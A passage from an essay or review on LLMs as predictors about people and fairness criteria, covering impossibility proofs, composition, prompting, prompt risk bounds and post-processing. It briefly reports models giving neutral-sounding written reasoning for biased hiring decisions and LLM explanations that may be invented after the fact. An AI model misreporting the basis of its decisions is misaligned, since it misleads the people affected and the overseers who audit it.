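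All of this seems right, but it matters less for a predictor than it first appears. A model trained on text about women can't determine from that training alone whether a particular applicant is a woman. The bank can get the weak guarantee described earlier by leaving gender out of the prompt, though the model may still infer it from a first name. Group fairness doesn't require ignorance of gender, and the bank has to know the gender of each person in its test data to compare error rates between men and women.

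Hiding information can also backfire. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that when a decision maker only wants accurate predictions, deleting a feature can widen the gap in error rates between groups or narrow it, depending on which other features the model has. This can happen even if the deleted feature has no correlation with group membership. Losing unawareness therefore means losing a guarantee that was of little value even without an LLM.

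### Fair to which population?

Developers of a tool that predicts reoffending usually aim for fairness in one jurisdiction, with its particular mix of people. Anthis and colleagues argue that an LLM has no such target population, because its training text is not a list of people and their characteristics, and its users may be anywhere. They rely on a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no useful classifier satisfies demographic parity in every population.

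The proof starts with any rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Such a rule must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If half of a population is like the first person and half is like the second, the rule accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, which is the largest possible violation of demographic parity.

A rule can also fail a fairness criterion in less extreme populations. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than 40,000 dollars. In one town, 60% of each of two groups earn that much, so the rule satisfies demographic parity. In another town, the shares are 70% and 30%, and the same rule produces a gap in approval rates of 40 percentage points.

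This proof applies equally to a language model, an income cut-off, COMPAS and a human loan officer, so it can't be a reason to prefer any of the others to a language model. It also doesn't cover the case where the population is fixed and the designer knows it. Lechner and colleagues point out that demographic parity is achievable in that case.

Lechner and colleagues have another result that fits LLMs better, because it concerns a "representation", an encoding of people's data that many users share for different tasks. An LLM's internal encoding of a text is somewhat similar. Suppose the encoding lets one user predict perfectly who will repay a loan and another predict perfectly who will finish a degree. A malicious user could then use the loan predictor to allocate university places, or the degree predictor to allocate loans. They prove that both misuses can satisfy equalized odds only if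 the two groups have equal repayment rates and equal graduation rates. Real groups don't meet this condition, so a shared encoding that is accurate enough for both tasks cannot also prevent misuse.

Other researchers have published more hopeful results about shared representations. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees on several group criteria for tasks the designer does not know in advance, but it guarantees exact fairness on all the criteria only when they do not conflict. Lechner and colleagues think most positive results in this field depend on the designer having access to the population later used to judge fairness.

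The result about misuse matters to a company that wants to release one model and promise that no customer can discriminate with it, but much less to a bank that wants to be fair. The bank needs only one classifier that is both fair and accurate enough, and Lechner and colleagues show that adding information to an encoding never rules out such a classifier. A richer encoding gives the bank more ways to avoid discriminating, even though it also gives malicious users more ways to discriminate.

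The lack of a training population creates extra work in practice. If a bank trains a regression on a random sample of its own applicants, the training data already give some indication of how the model will perform on future applicants. An LLM's training text gives none that anyone can quantify, so the bank has to collect labelled cases separately and make sure the model has not seen them before, which is difficult with public data such as the Florida court records. Lechner and colleagues also note that university applicants differ between programmes and between years, so a guarantee for one use still needs renewing.

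### A different rule for every use

The number of checks grows quickly. Suppose a developer wants to test 20 uses in 50 countries for six sensitive attributes, alone and in every combination. Six attributes make 63 combinations, which means 63,000 checks. If each check required the known outcomes of only 300 people, the developer would need almost 19 million outcomes. A bank with one use in one country would need 63 checks, which is still a lot of work but not unreasonable.

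More effort would not solve the whole problem, because some uses require information that others should exclude. Anthis and colleagues point out that a lender may want to exclude gender, while someone drafting an email about a delicate situation at work may need to convey it. Information about pregnancy can be essential to a medical decision. If a developer removed such information from the model to suit lenders, the model would work less well for doctors.

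Removing information about gender from a language model is also difficult. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a widely used set of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) associated "computer programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women. Researchers then tried to remove the gender dimension from such vectors. Gonen and Goldberg reported in 2019 that this mostly hid the bias, because words that had shared a gender association stayed close to one another. Anthis and colleagues conclude that a developer would have to alter relationships inside an LLM very precisely, and only for the task at hand, which current methods cannot do.

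The bank can instead keep its own copy of the general model, or leave the model unchanged and correct its scores. Ji and colleagues describe a framework for correcting scores, which adjusts a model's predictions until they satisfy fairness guarantees for many groups. The opposing demands are a good argument against a single "fair LLM" for everyone, and I don't expect anyone to build one, but a lender can still enforce a rule on its own lending scores.

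Individual fairness requires a measure of similarity between people, and counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. Anthis and colleagues doubt that anyone could choose either one so that it works across all the uses of an LLM. They add that the causal structure is often hard to identify even for a single task. The bank would face that last difficulty whether it used an LLM or a regression.

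### Fair parts, unfair whole

Few LLMs are used alone. For example, one model may summarise a patient's notes and another may score the summary. Anthis and colleagues warn that even if each part of such a system is guaranteed to be fair, the whole system may not be, a point they take from Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018).

The smallest example in that paper works like this when put in terms of loans. Two lenders use the same rule, which decides partly at random, and a borrower needs only one loan. Everyone in Group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance with each lender. Half of Group A is highly qualified and certain of a loan, while the other half is weakly qualified and has a 50% chance. The average is 75% in both groups, so each lender satisfies demographic parity. If everyone applies to both lenders, the chances of getting at least one loan are

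$$\text{Group B: } 1 - 0.25^2 = 0.9375 \qquad \text{Group A: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5^2) = 0.875$$

Two fair lenders have produced a gap of about six percentage points. A second chance helps a moderately qualified person a lot and does nothing for someone who was already certain to get a loan.

It is debatable how unfair this is. As Dwork and Ilvento observe, the second application brought everyone's chances closer together. The example also depends on the two decisions being independent. If both lenders ran the same LLM with the same prompt and no randomness, they would give each applicant the same answer. The gap would disappear, but an applicant rejected by one lender would have no chance with the other.

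Their advertising example is more worrying. An employer bids equally to show a job ad to qualified men and women, but a seller of household goods bids more to reach new mothers. The website shows whichever ad has the higher bid, so fewer women see the job ad. If the employer notices and raises its bids for women in general, it reaches more women without children, but new mothers still see the other ad. Men and women now see the job ad at the same average rate, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal that new mothers still don't see it.

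Dwork and Ilvento also found ways to combine parts fairly. For example, the website could pick an advertiser at random and then run only that advertiser's fair rule. This preserves fairness for each advertiser without requiring them to coordinate, but the website shows fewer ads.

When an LLM system is inside one organisation, as at the hospital, the organisation can test the summariser and the scorer together as one predictor that takes in notes and outputs a risk. It can't rely on a certificate from the supplier of either part. Where several organisations affect the same person, as the lenders and the advertisers do, no single organisation can test the whole system, whatever software they use.

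### What the impossibility argument leaves open

Anthis and colleagues also make an argument about websites whose content an LLM reuses without sending them visitors, but it has no bearing on predictions about people. They write that their analysis was "not developed mathematically" and that a mathematical version would depend on its assumptions and definitions. They allow that new technical frameworks might get around the problems, and they leave open how far an LLM could partly satisfy the existing criteria in practice. The "impossibility" in their title is thus a judgement about what is feasible, not a proven result like the theorems they cite.

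Anthis and colleagues consider some work tractable. They say developers should first share information on how people use their models. Researchers should then evaluate models in specific contexts and connect each test to a real use and a real harm, since Anthis and colleagues doubt that trick questions about pronouns reveal much about fairness. People cannot test every context by hand, so they would also let AI systems do some of the evaluation, despite the risk that those systems have biases of their own. A bank would have to test each use separately anyway, so the critics and a careful user of LLMs largely agree on this point.

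### Can anyone evaluate a general-purpose tool?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University raises a more practical objection in *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, a set of slides that the Colorado General Assembly published. Colorado passed a law on AI in "consequential decisions" in 2024 and has since replaced it with a narrower one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

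Venkatasubramanian's example of an older tool predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years of a first report. Developers built such tools for one task, usually with data collected for it. An evaluator could wait two years and count the children who did enter care. The evaluator also knew what kind of inputs to expect and could repeat the test and get the same result. Venkatasubramanian says there were ways to decide whether to use these tools and how to reduce their harm, though he does not claim the tools were good. He argues that general-purpose AI has no specific task, no known range of inputs and no reproducible evaluation.

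The objection about the task no longer applies once somebody chooses a task. An agency can ask an LLM the foster-care question and compare its answers with the same two-year outcomes. Cruz and colleagues did the equivalent for income, and Ren and colleagues did it for 316 tasks.

Inputs are a harder problem. If the prompt is a fixed form, the evaluator knows as much about the inputs as with an older tool. But an agency might want an LLM because it can read a caseworker's notes, which can contain anything. The agency then has to test the model on real notes and test it again when caseworkers start writing differently.

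Reproducibility depends mostly on who controls the model. An agency that runs a model with public weights on its own computers can keep the version, prompt and settings fixed. If it rents a model over the internet, it needs the supplier to do this, and Ji and colleagues warn that biases may return when developers update or retrain a model. Randomness in the answers is less of an obstacle because a guarantee can cover the average over repeated runs, although a family may reasonably object if a second run would have changed the decision.

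Venkatasubramanian also contrasts the 137 parameters of COMPAS with the 175 billion of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. One of the COMPAS parameters is the defendant's ZIP code, while an LLM parameter is a weight in, for example, layer 54. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ZIP code is an input and the weight is part of the model, and an LLM's inputs can be just as readable. His point about explanations is stronger. An LLM can write out reasons for its answer, but it may invent them or add them after the fact, so the reasons also need checking. A parent who wants to appeal a score needs to know what produced it.

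He concludes that general-purpose AI is acceptable when the stakes are low, as in summarising documents; when someone can independently verify the output, as with computer code; or when a wider system of accountability surrounds it, as in drug discovery. For consequential decisions, he would allow it only if people can evaluate it reliably and reproducibly for the specific task, with a clear understanding of the inputs, and if those affected receive explanations and can seek redress. He adds that research is ongoing. By setting these conditions, demanding as they are, he implies that an LLM could in principle meet them.

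### Built to continue text

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, makes the broadest objection in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*: "Next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety." He was writing about guardrails, the measures that stop a chatbot from helping with something dangerous. He argues that every guardrail so far has been either too restrictive or too permissive, and that the problem lies with generative AI in general, not with any one company.

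Guardrails have to withstand people who can type anything and who keep trying until something works. A predictor that reads a fixed form gives people much less room to manipulate it, although applicants who can submit free text have somewhat more. Balancing strictness and leniency is also easier in prediction, because developers do it by choosing a threshold and can use labelled cases to measure how many false alarms and missed cases each threshold produces.

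The training objective of an LLM does not include safety, just as the objective of an ordinary logistic regression does not include equal error rates. The Clopper–Pearson bound is calculated by counting failures, regardless of what the predictor was built for. Marcus's point is a good reason to expect no guarantee from an untested LLM, but it does not rule out a statistical guarantee from testing.

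*Forecasting* (Denning, 2025) makes the most detailed case against LLMs as predictors. Peter Denning is a computer scientist and a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, whose magazine published the article. He starts by explaining that engineers trust a model if they have run it many times and its outputs were consistently close to what really happened. His example is a model of jobs queueing in a computer network, which reliably calculates the number of jobs completed per second to within 5%. Using a model to predict the future also requires assuming that the model will still be valid then and that the analyst can estimate the future values of its parameters. Even a well-validated queueing model can be off by more than 5% if the forecast workload is wrong.

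According to Denning, LLMs fail at the start of this process because nobody can define the correct output for their main tasks, such as holding a conversation or writing a summary or a poem, so there is no error to measure. Training on human ratings has improved LLMs but has not produced guarantees. He also points to hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical answers, and puts their rate under 5% in general use but above 70% in some narrow domains such as law.

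The argument about fuzziness does not apply to the predictions in question here. A borrower repays or does not, and a patient is alive after 90 days or is not, so an evaluator can measure the error as Denning recommends. If the system reads only the probabilities of two answer letters, a hallucination is a wrong score, and the evaluator counts it with the other errors. The LLMs in the census study passed this kind of test on ranking but failed it badly on calibration. That failure is a result about those models and does not show that validation is impossible.

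Denning instead recommends plain neural networks, which do not feed their own output back in as an LLM does when it writes. He relies on a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any bounded continuous function to within a chosen error. The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but not that training will find it or that a limited sample shows what the function does between the sampled points. The theorem also fits human outcomes poorly, because two people with identical records can have different futures. Denning warns that networks that assign labels can be fragile, since changing a few pixels can change an image's label. The contrast with LLMs is also smaller than he suggests, because an LLM feeds nothing back into itself when a system takes the probabilities of the answer letters straight after the prompt.

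His practical advice is better than this part of his theory. He tells people who need reliable predictions to use a conventional network where they can, and to verify an LLM independently before acting on its output. When outcomes are plentiful and the data fit in a table, a conventional model is usually the better choice, though not necessarily a neural network. In the census study, it was XGBoost. But a hospital with 300 labelled discharge summaries has too few to train a new model to read medical prose, though enough to put a useful bound on how often an existing LLM makes a given mistake.

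## Can better prompts make predictions fair?

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to change an LLM's predictions, because it needs no training and works even with a model rented over the internet. The prompt can include an instruction, such as a warning not to discriminate, or solved examples, which researchers call in-context learning. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) uses solved examples in a prompt for census records. The prompt describes a 17-year-old man who works 20 hours a week and gives the answer "less than or equal to 50K". It then describes a 24-year-old saleswoman, and the model has to fill in the answer for her.

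Prompting does not change the model's weights. The added text affects a prediction only because it is part of the passage that the model continues. It can greatly change the probabilities of the answers, but a prompt alone does not guarantee fairness, because nothing in the program checks that the answers for different people meet a fairness criterion.

### Telling the model to be fair

Early evidence suggested that fairness instructions were very effective. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and varied the age, race and gender of the person in each. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. Adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination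 is illegal, removed most of these differences. The decisions were invented, so nobody could check whether the model's answers were right.

The effect does not hold in a more realistic task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept anti-bias instructions in every hiring prompt and added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had shown almost no bias, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then invited some groups to interview up to 12 percentage points more often than others. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. These figures are averages over four anti-bias instructions, so one badly worded instruction is unlikely to explain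 them.

An employer who had tested the instruction on plain résumés would have missed all of this. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have helped either, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all their tests by changing the models' internal activations. They found the directions that correspond to race and gender, and moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This result is also measured rather than proven, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

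Some instructions go further and specify selection rates. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested three instructions on Adult, a 1994 US census dataset that most studies in this field use to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars. They told the models to ignore sex, to select women and men at the same rate, or to select women slightly more often. None of the instructions worked well across all four models.

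They then automated the search. In each of 100 rounds, an LLM proposed an instruction, a program measured the selection rates it produced, and the LLM used those rates to propose the next instruction. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, so a ratio of 1 means demographic parity. With Llama 3 8B, the ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.94 and accuracy did not change. With Mistral 7B, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.55.

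Even in the good result, some of the improvement may be luck. Cherepanova and colleagues had set aside only 50 labelled records to check accuracy, so they measured parity on the test records and picked the best instructions by that measure. The hospital that tried 20 prompts on the same patients had the same problem.

### Showing the model examples

Examples in the prompt give finer control. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised the share of high earners among the examples that accompanied women's records, Llama 3 8B classified more women as high earners, until it selected women more often than men. A user can raise or lower selection rates this way but has to measure the result. Other fairness measures can also get worse. For Mistral 7B on newer census income data, the best mix of examples raised the parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 and left accuracy at 76%, but lowered the equalized odds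 ratio from 0.89 to 0.59.

The choice of people in a prompt's examples also affects fairness. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (Hu, Liu and Du, 2024) compared different mixes of women and men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Adult dataset, the parity ratio was 0.41 without examples, 0.65 with equal numbers of women and men, and 0.68 with women only. Accuracy rose from 69% to 73% in both cases with examples.

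To find out why, they changed only the stated sex in the examples. Relabelling the women as men lowered the ratio from 0.71 to 0.59, and relabelling men as women raised it from 0.51 to 0.59. So the word "female" itself had an effect, apart from the jobs and incomes of the women described, though the experiment does not show why.

Hu and colleagues also built a search for good examples, called Fairness via Clustering-Genetic (FCG). It divides the training records into four subgroups by sex and income, then sorts each subgroup into eight clusters of similar people. From each cluster it keeps the five records nearest the centre, which leaves 160 candidates. It draws small sets of candidates, puts each set into a prompt, tries the prompt on validation records and gives the set a score:

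$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{pred}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{fair}}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements in predictive performance and fairness over a prompt with no examples, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls their relative weight. Each candidate's score is the average score of the sets it has appeared in. Candidates with high scores are more likely to be drawn again, which is the "genetic" part. After ten rounds, the method selects the top scorers. Eight examples of women chosen this way gave a parity ratio of 0.89 and an accuracy of 78%, compared with 0.73 and 75% for eight chosen at random.

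One odd method is to give the model wrong answers on purpose. Liu and colleagues put 50 examples in each prompt for GPT-3.5 and swapped their labels, so high earners were labelled as low earners and vice versa. On Adult, the true positive rates of women and men differed by 48 percentage points without examples and by 4 with flipped examples. Correctly labelled examples closed only part of the gap. But flipping the labels also made the predictions much less accurate.

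### Prompts against conventional methods

Hu and colleagues compared their prompts only with other prompts, but a bank would also want to know whether to use an LLM at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM and non-LLM methods on the same data in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They made six tasks from three public datasets, on income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and credit card default, using two sensitive attributes for each.

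Li and colleagues compared eight conventional ways to reduce bias with eight ways to choose 16 examples for an LLM. Of the conventional methods, three change the training data, one changes the training itself, two change the outputs, and two combine several models. Li and colleagues ran each of these with four kinds of model, including logistic regression and a neural network. For the LLM, they chose examples at random, with flipped labels, in three mixes of group and outcome, and in FCG versions of those mixes. GPT-4o mini made the main set of predictions.

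The conventional methods were both fairer and more accurate. Their average gaps were smaller by 48.3% for selection rates, 59.6% for true positive rates and 51.6% for a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. Their accuracy was about 76%, compared with about 69%, a relative difference of 11.1%. The advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance.

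The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. Li and colleagues code the favourable outcome as 1, so for COMPAS the gap is measured among people who did not reoffend.

| Task | Conventional methods | LLM prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Income, by race | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 9.5 | 49.1 |
| Credit default, by sex | 0.7 | 4.6 |
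| Credit default, by age | 2.0 | 7.3 |

The figure of "roughly half the bias" for conventional methods is an average of six tasks. It doesn't describe a typical task, because reoffending by race accounts for much of the result. Without that task, the conventional methods still have a real lead on the three fairness measures, but it falls to between 29% and 35%.

I find the spread of the LLM results more informative than their averages. On COMPAS, balancing the examples by sex cut the gap in selection rates to 1.5 points, smaller than with any conventional method. Balancing them by race left a gap of 55 points, so the result for sex would have been a very poor guide to the result for race. Flipped labels reduced accuracy on COMPAS to 44% in the race task, worse than a coin toss.

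The conventional models learned from 80% of each dataset, while each prompt held only 16 examples. When Cherepanova and colleagues trained a conventional model with a fairness constraint on only 50 records from Adult, its parity ratio was 0.57. Llama 3 8B, given an instruction found by search, reached 0.94 at nearly the same accuracy. They chose instructions on the test set, which favours the LLM, but the gap is large. The results of Li and colleagues therefore apply more directly to a bank with years of repayment records than to a hospital with 300 labelled patients.

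GPT-4o mini is a small and rather old model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, though only on Adult. The conventional methods still had gaps 35% to 60% smaller and accuracy about 8% to 9% higher. The examples caused some of the accuracy deficit. Without any examples, GPT-5 got 83% right, the same as the conventional average in the sex task, but its gap in selection rates was 26 points, compared with 11 for the conventional methods. With flipped labels, its accuracy in the race task fell to 54%, so a stronger model can apparently learn wrong labels very well.

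### How balanced tests flattered the prompts

Earlier papers had reported much better results for prompts. Li and colleagues point out that those papers used test sets with equal numbers of each group and each outcome, which no real population has. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a predictor has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, and that 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners. It selects

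$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 31\% \text{ of men} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 17\% \text{ of women}$$

That is a gap of 14 points. In a test set where half of each group are high earners, the same predictor selects 45% of both groups.

Li and colleagues ran the LLM methods on 512 Adult records with balanced proportions and on 512 drawn at random. The gap in selection rates was 138% larger on the random records, as expected. The gap in true positive rates was also 50% larger, which is harder to explain because balancing the outcomes should not change a rate computed only among high earners. That increase came entirely from the race task and is probably mostly noise, since a random sample of 512 contains few high earners from the minority group. In the main comparison, which kept natural proportions but used a fifth of the whole dataset for testing, the gap in true positive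 rates was no larger than on the balanced records. Balanced tests therefore mainly distort demographic parity, though a small test set can distort the other fairness measures.

Li and colleagues also tested whether LLMs would catch up if they could learn from all the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, that is, trained them further on the full training sets. In some versions, a conventional method cleaned the data first. Fine-tuning on cleaned data gave gaps 42% to 54% smaller than prompting did, and accuracy 11% higher. When GPT-4o mini was fine-tuned on the raw COMPAS data, its true positive rates differed by 62 points between races, and one of the cleaning methods reduced this gap to 5.

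Fine-tuning made the LLMs competitive with the conventional methods, but not better. It did significantly better in 9 of the 24 comparisons of predictive performance and in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness. Each task and strategy took about an hour of training and cost about eight dollars. A bank could easily afford that, so the stronger objection is that its system would be more complicated without being fairer.

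### Choosing a prompt with a guarantee

Trying several prompts is not a mistake in itself, provided that the statistics take it into account. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, turned this idea into a general method. The user picks a loss, which scores a single answer, and a risk, which summarises the losses over the population, for example their average. The user also sets the highest acceptable risk $\alpha$ and the permitted chance of error $\delta$. The method then returns a set $\hat{P}$ of prompts for which

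$$P\big(R(p) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } p \in \hat{P}\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $R(p)$ is the true risk with prompt $p$. To get there, it runs every candidate on held-out cases, computes an upper bound on each one's risk, and discards those whose bound exceeds $\alpha$. The bounds allow for the number of candidates. Because the statement covers all the surviving prompts at once, the user may then choose the most accurate survivor, using the same data, without weakening the guarantee.

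The hospital's test fits this scheme if the loss is 1 for a patient who gets a low risk score and then dies, and 0 otherwise. With 20 candidate prompts, a limit of 2% and 95% confidence, a prompt tested on 300 patients passes only if it makes no such mistakes. A prompt tested on 1,000 patients can make up to eight and still pass.

The candidate prompts must be fixed before the test, though. The searches by Cherepanova and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues use feedback from data to produce new prompts. If the same data then supplied the bounds, dividing the error chance by the number of finished prompts would not be enough. Searching on one set of records and running Prompt Risk Control on another solves this problem.

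An average loss can hide bad outcomes for a minority, so Zollo and colleagues also bound other summaries of the losses. One is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 15%. Another is the difference between two groups' median losses. To bound it, the method bounds each group's median from above and below, then takes the largest difference those bounds allow. A third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone bears the same loss and approaches 1 when a few people bear nearly all of it.

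These measures suit graded losses, such as the quality of a summary, better than yes-or-no predictions. If a system is wrong about a share $q$ of people, the Gini coefficient of its losses is $1-q$. A system that is wrong about 1% of people therefore scores 0.99, while one that is wrong about half of them scores 0.5, which counts as more equal. The median loss is zero in any group where fewer than half the predictions are wrong, so it does not reflect differences between error rates below 50%. A bank should bound each group's error rate directly, which requires enough labelled cases from each group.

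Zollo and colleagues did not test predictions about people. In their main experiment, they tested 20 chatbot prompts on 3,500 queries to find one that kept the toxicity score of 92.5% of answers at or below 0.05. The prompt that gave the most helpful answers on average broke this limit on new queries, while the one their method selected kept to it. The two prompts differed only in phrases such as "be friendly" and "being kind", so the wording gave no sign of which was safe. In another experiment, on summaries of medical questions, limiting the Gini coefficient made quality more equal but lowered the average somewhat.

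Like other statistical bounds, the guarantee does not cover individuals, and it holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the population in which the prompt will be used. It also depends on how well the loss measures harm. The chatbot result, for example, limits the scores given by a toxicity-rating program, not toxicity as a person would judge it. Possibly no candidate prompt will pass, which I think is a strength because the hospital then learns that none of them is acceptable.

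Zollo and colleagues can relax the requirement about test cases when the mix of inputs changes but the losses for any given input do not. Their method then reweights old scored cases to resemble new unscored ones. They tried this on a single prompt, moving from ordinary queries to deliberately hostile ones. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity failed because it was 0.00078, below the true value of 0.00083. The corrected bound, 0.015, held, but it was nearly 19 times the true value. The correction would not help a hospital where a new treatment has changed the risk for patients with the same records.

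### Agents that check the answers

Another approach leaves the first prompt unchanged and checks the answer. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027) describes a system of three LLM agents. The first answers the user. The second, a judge, compares the answer with 15 guidelines drawn from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and labels it safe or unsafe. The judge does not see the user's question, so that the context cannot affect its label. The third, a refiner, rewrites an unsafe answer and returns it to the judge, repeating this until the judge labels it safe.

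The preliminary test used 262 prompts that the researchers had made progressively more provocative, and eight ways of assigning GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the three roles. The judge eventually rated every answer "safe", but the loop stops only when it does, so the 100% success rate shows little more than that every loop ended. Most loops took one or two rewrites, but the longest took 144. If a judge wrongly accepted only 2% of bad answers, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of accepting a bad answer within 144 attempts.

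The judges also disagreed widely. With Claude answering and GPT refining, a GPT judge recorded 1,763 violations and a Claude judge recorded 445. Parziale and colleagues suggest that GPT is stricter with Claude's answers. Without human ratings of the same answers, we cannot tell whether GPT raised false alarms or Claude missed real violations. The researchers plan to test each part of the design later, including whether repeated rewriting works better than a single attempt.

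The design suits advice and conversation better than prediction. If the answer is only "yes" or "14%", a judge that cannot see the question has nothing to assess. The judge also sees only one answer at a time, so it can't detect that one group gets "yes" twice as often as another. One of the guidelines also forbids assessing a person's criminal risk from personal characteristics, which would rule out most of what COMPAS does.

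Cherepanova and colleagues tried self-checking that does look at groups. Their LLM made predictions for 40 people at a time, compared the selection rates of women and men, and changed borderline answers if the rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet on Adult, this raised the parity ratio from 0.50 to 0.98 and lowered accuracy from 79% to 73%. On a task about public health insurance, the ratio got worse. With this method, a person's prediction could depend on who else was in the batch, and two similar people could get different answers.

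An organisation could still get a guarantee for either system by treating the whole loop as one predictor. It would need people to label a random sample of the final answers. It could then bound the rate of unfair answers, or each group's error rate, as it would for a single prompt.

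## Can a fairness rule be enforced on one prediction task?

A bank that cannot rely on a prompt can leave the LLM as it is and add a small program that turns the model's probabilities into decisions that meet a fairness rule. Researchers call this post-processing, and it works even with a model that the bank rents over the internet. A bank that trains its own model can instead impose the rule during training. Researchers have proved theorems about both approaches. Both usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and a small example shows why.

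### The cheapest way to equal approval rates

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and knows everyone's true chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 60 |

The lender makes the most correct predictions by approving everyone with a chance above 0.5, which is 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B. In Group A it can expect 40 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.8 = 80 correct predictions. In Group B it can expect 78, so its overall accuracy is 79%.

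Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so the lender has to change some decisions. Rejecting an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying lowers the probability of a correct prediction from 0.6 to 0.4, a loss of 0.2. Approving an applicant with a 0.2 chance lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2, a loss of 0.6. The lender therefore loses the least accuracy by rejecting the 20 applicants in Group A with a 0.6 chance. Both groups then have a 40% approval rate, and accuracy falls to 77%. Approving 20 more people in Group B would also equalise the rates, at 60%, but accuracy would fall to 73%.

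The lender's cheapest solution could be a cutoff of 0.7 for Group A and 0.3 for Group B. Group B would get no more loans than with a cutoff of 0.5, because nobody in that group has a chance of repaying that falls between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Why the rest of the file doesn't matter

Real applicants have long files, and the lender may not know which group they belong to. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) derives the most accurate fair rule for this general case. The rule needs very little information about each person.

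Write $\pi(x)$ for the chance that a rule approves a person with file $x$, and $p(x)$ for the chance that this person repays. The prediction is correct with probability $\pi(x)\,p(x) + (1-\pi(x))(1-p(x))$. The approval rate in group $a$ is

$$P(\text{approved} \mid G=a) = \frac{E\big[\,P(G=a \mid x)\;\pi(x)\,\big]}{P(G=a)}$$

where $E$ is the average over all applicants. In both expressions, the file matters only through the chance of repaying and the chance of belonging to each group. If two applicants match on these numbers, the lender can swap their decisions without changing its expected accuracy or the approval rates. So once the lender has these numbers, nothing else in the file can improve the rule. For equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome, it needs the chance that a person belongs to group $a$ and has outcome $y$.

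The most accurate rule then gives each person the answer $y$ with the lowest total of

$$r(x,y) + \sum_k g(x,k)\, w(y,k)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ is wrong, and $g(x,k)$ is the chance that the person belongs to group $k$. The weight $w(y,k)$ is a penalty or bonus for giving that answer to that group. The weights come from solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In the lending example, a penalty of 0.4 on approvals in Group A and a bonus of 0.4 in Group B produce the cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.3. When the group is uncertain, the cutoff is an average of the two groups' cutoffs, weighted by the chance of belonging to each. An applicant with a 75% chance of being in Group A would have a cutoff of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

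The best rule sometimes has to choose between applicants at random. Suppose the lender is allowed a gap of 10 percentage points. It then needs to reject only 10 of the 20 middling applicants in Group A, but all 20 have the same score. Xian and Zhao break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. They acknowledge that people may find it unfair when two applicants with the same file get different answers. A lender that wants to avoid this has to accept approximate equality.

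The result covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It does not cover calibration or predictive parity, because those criteria depend on outcomes among people who received a given prediction, and that set of people changes with the rule.

### When equality helps nobody

In the example, 20 people in Group A lose their loans, although 12 of them would have repaid, and nobody in Group B gains. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness software does this routinely because developers ask for equality with the smallest loss of accuracy. Accuracy falls least when the software changes the least certain predictions, and some of those are for people in the better-off group.

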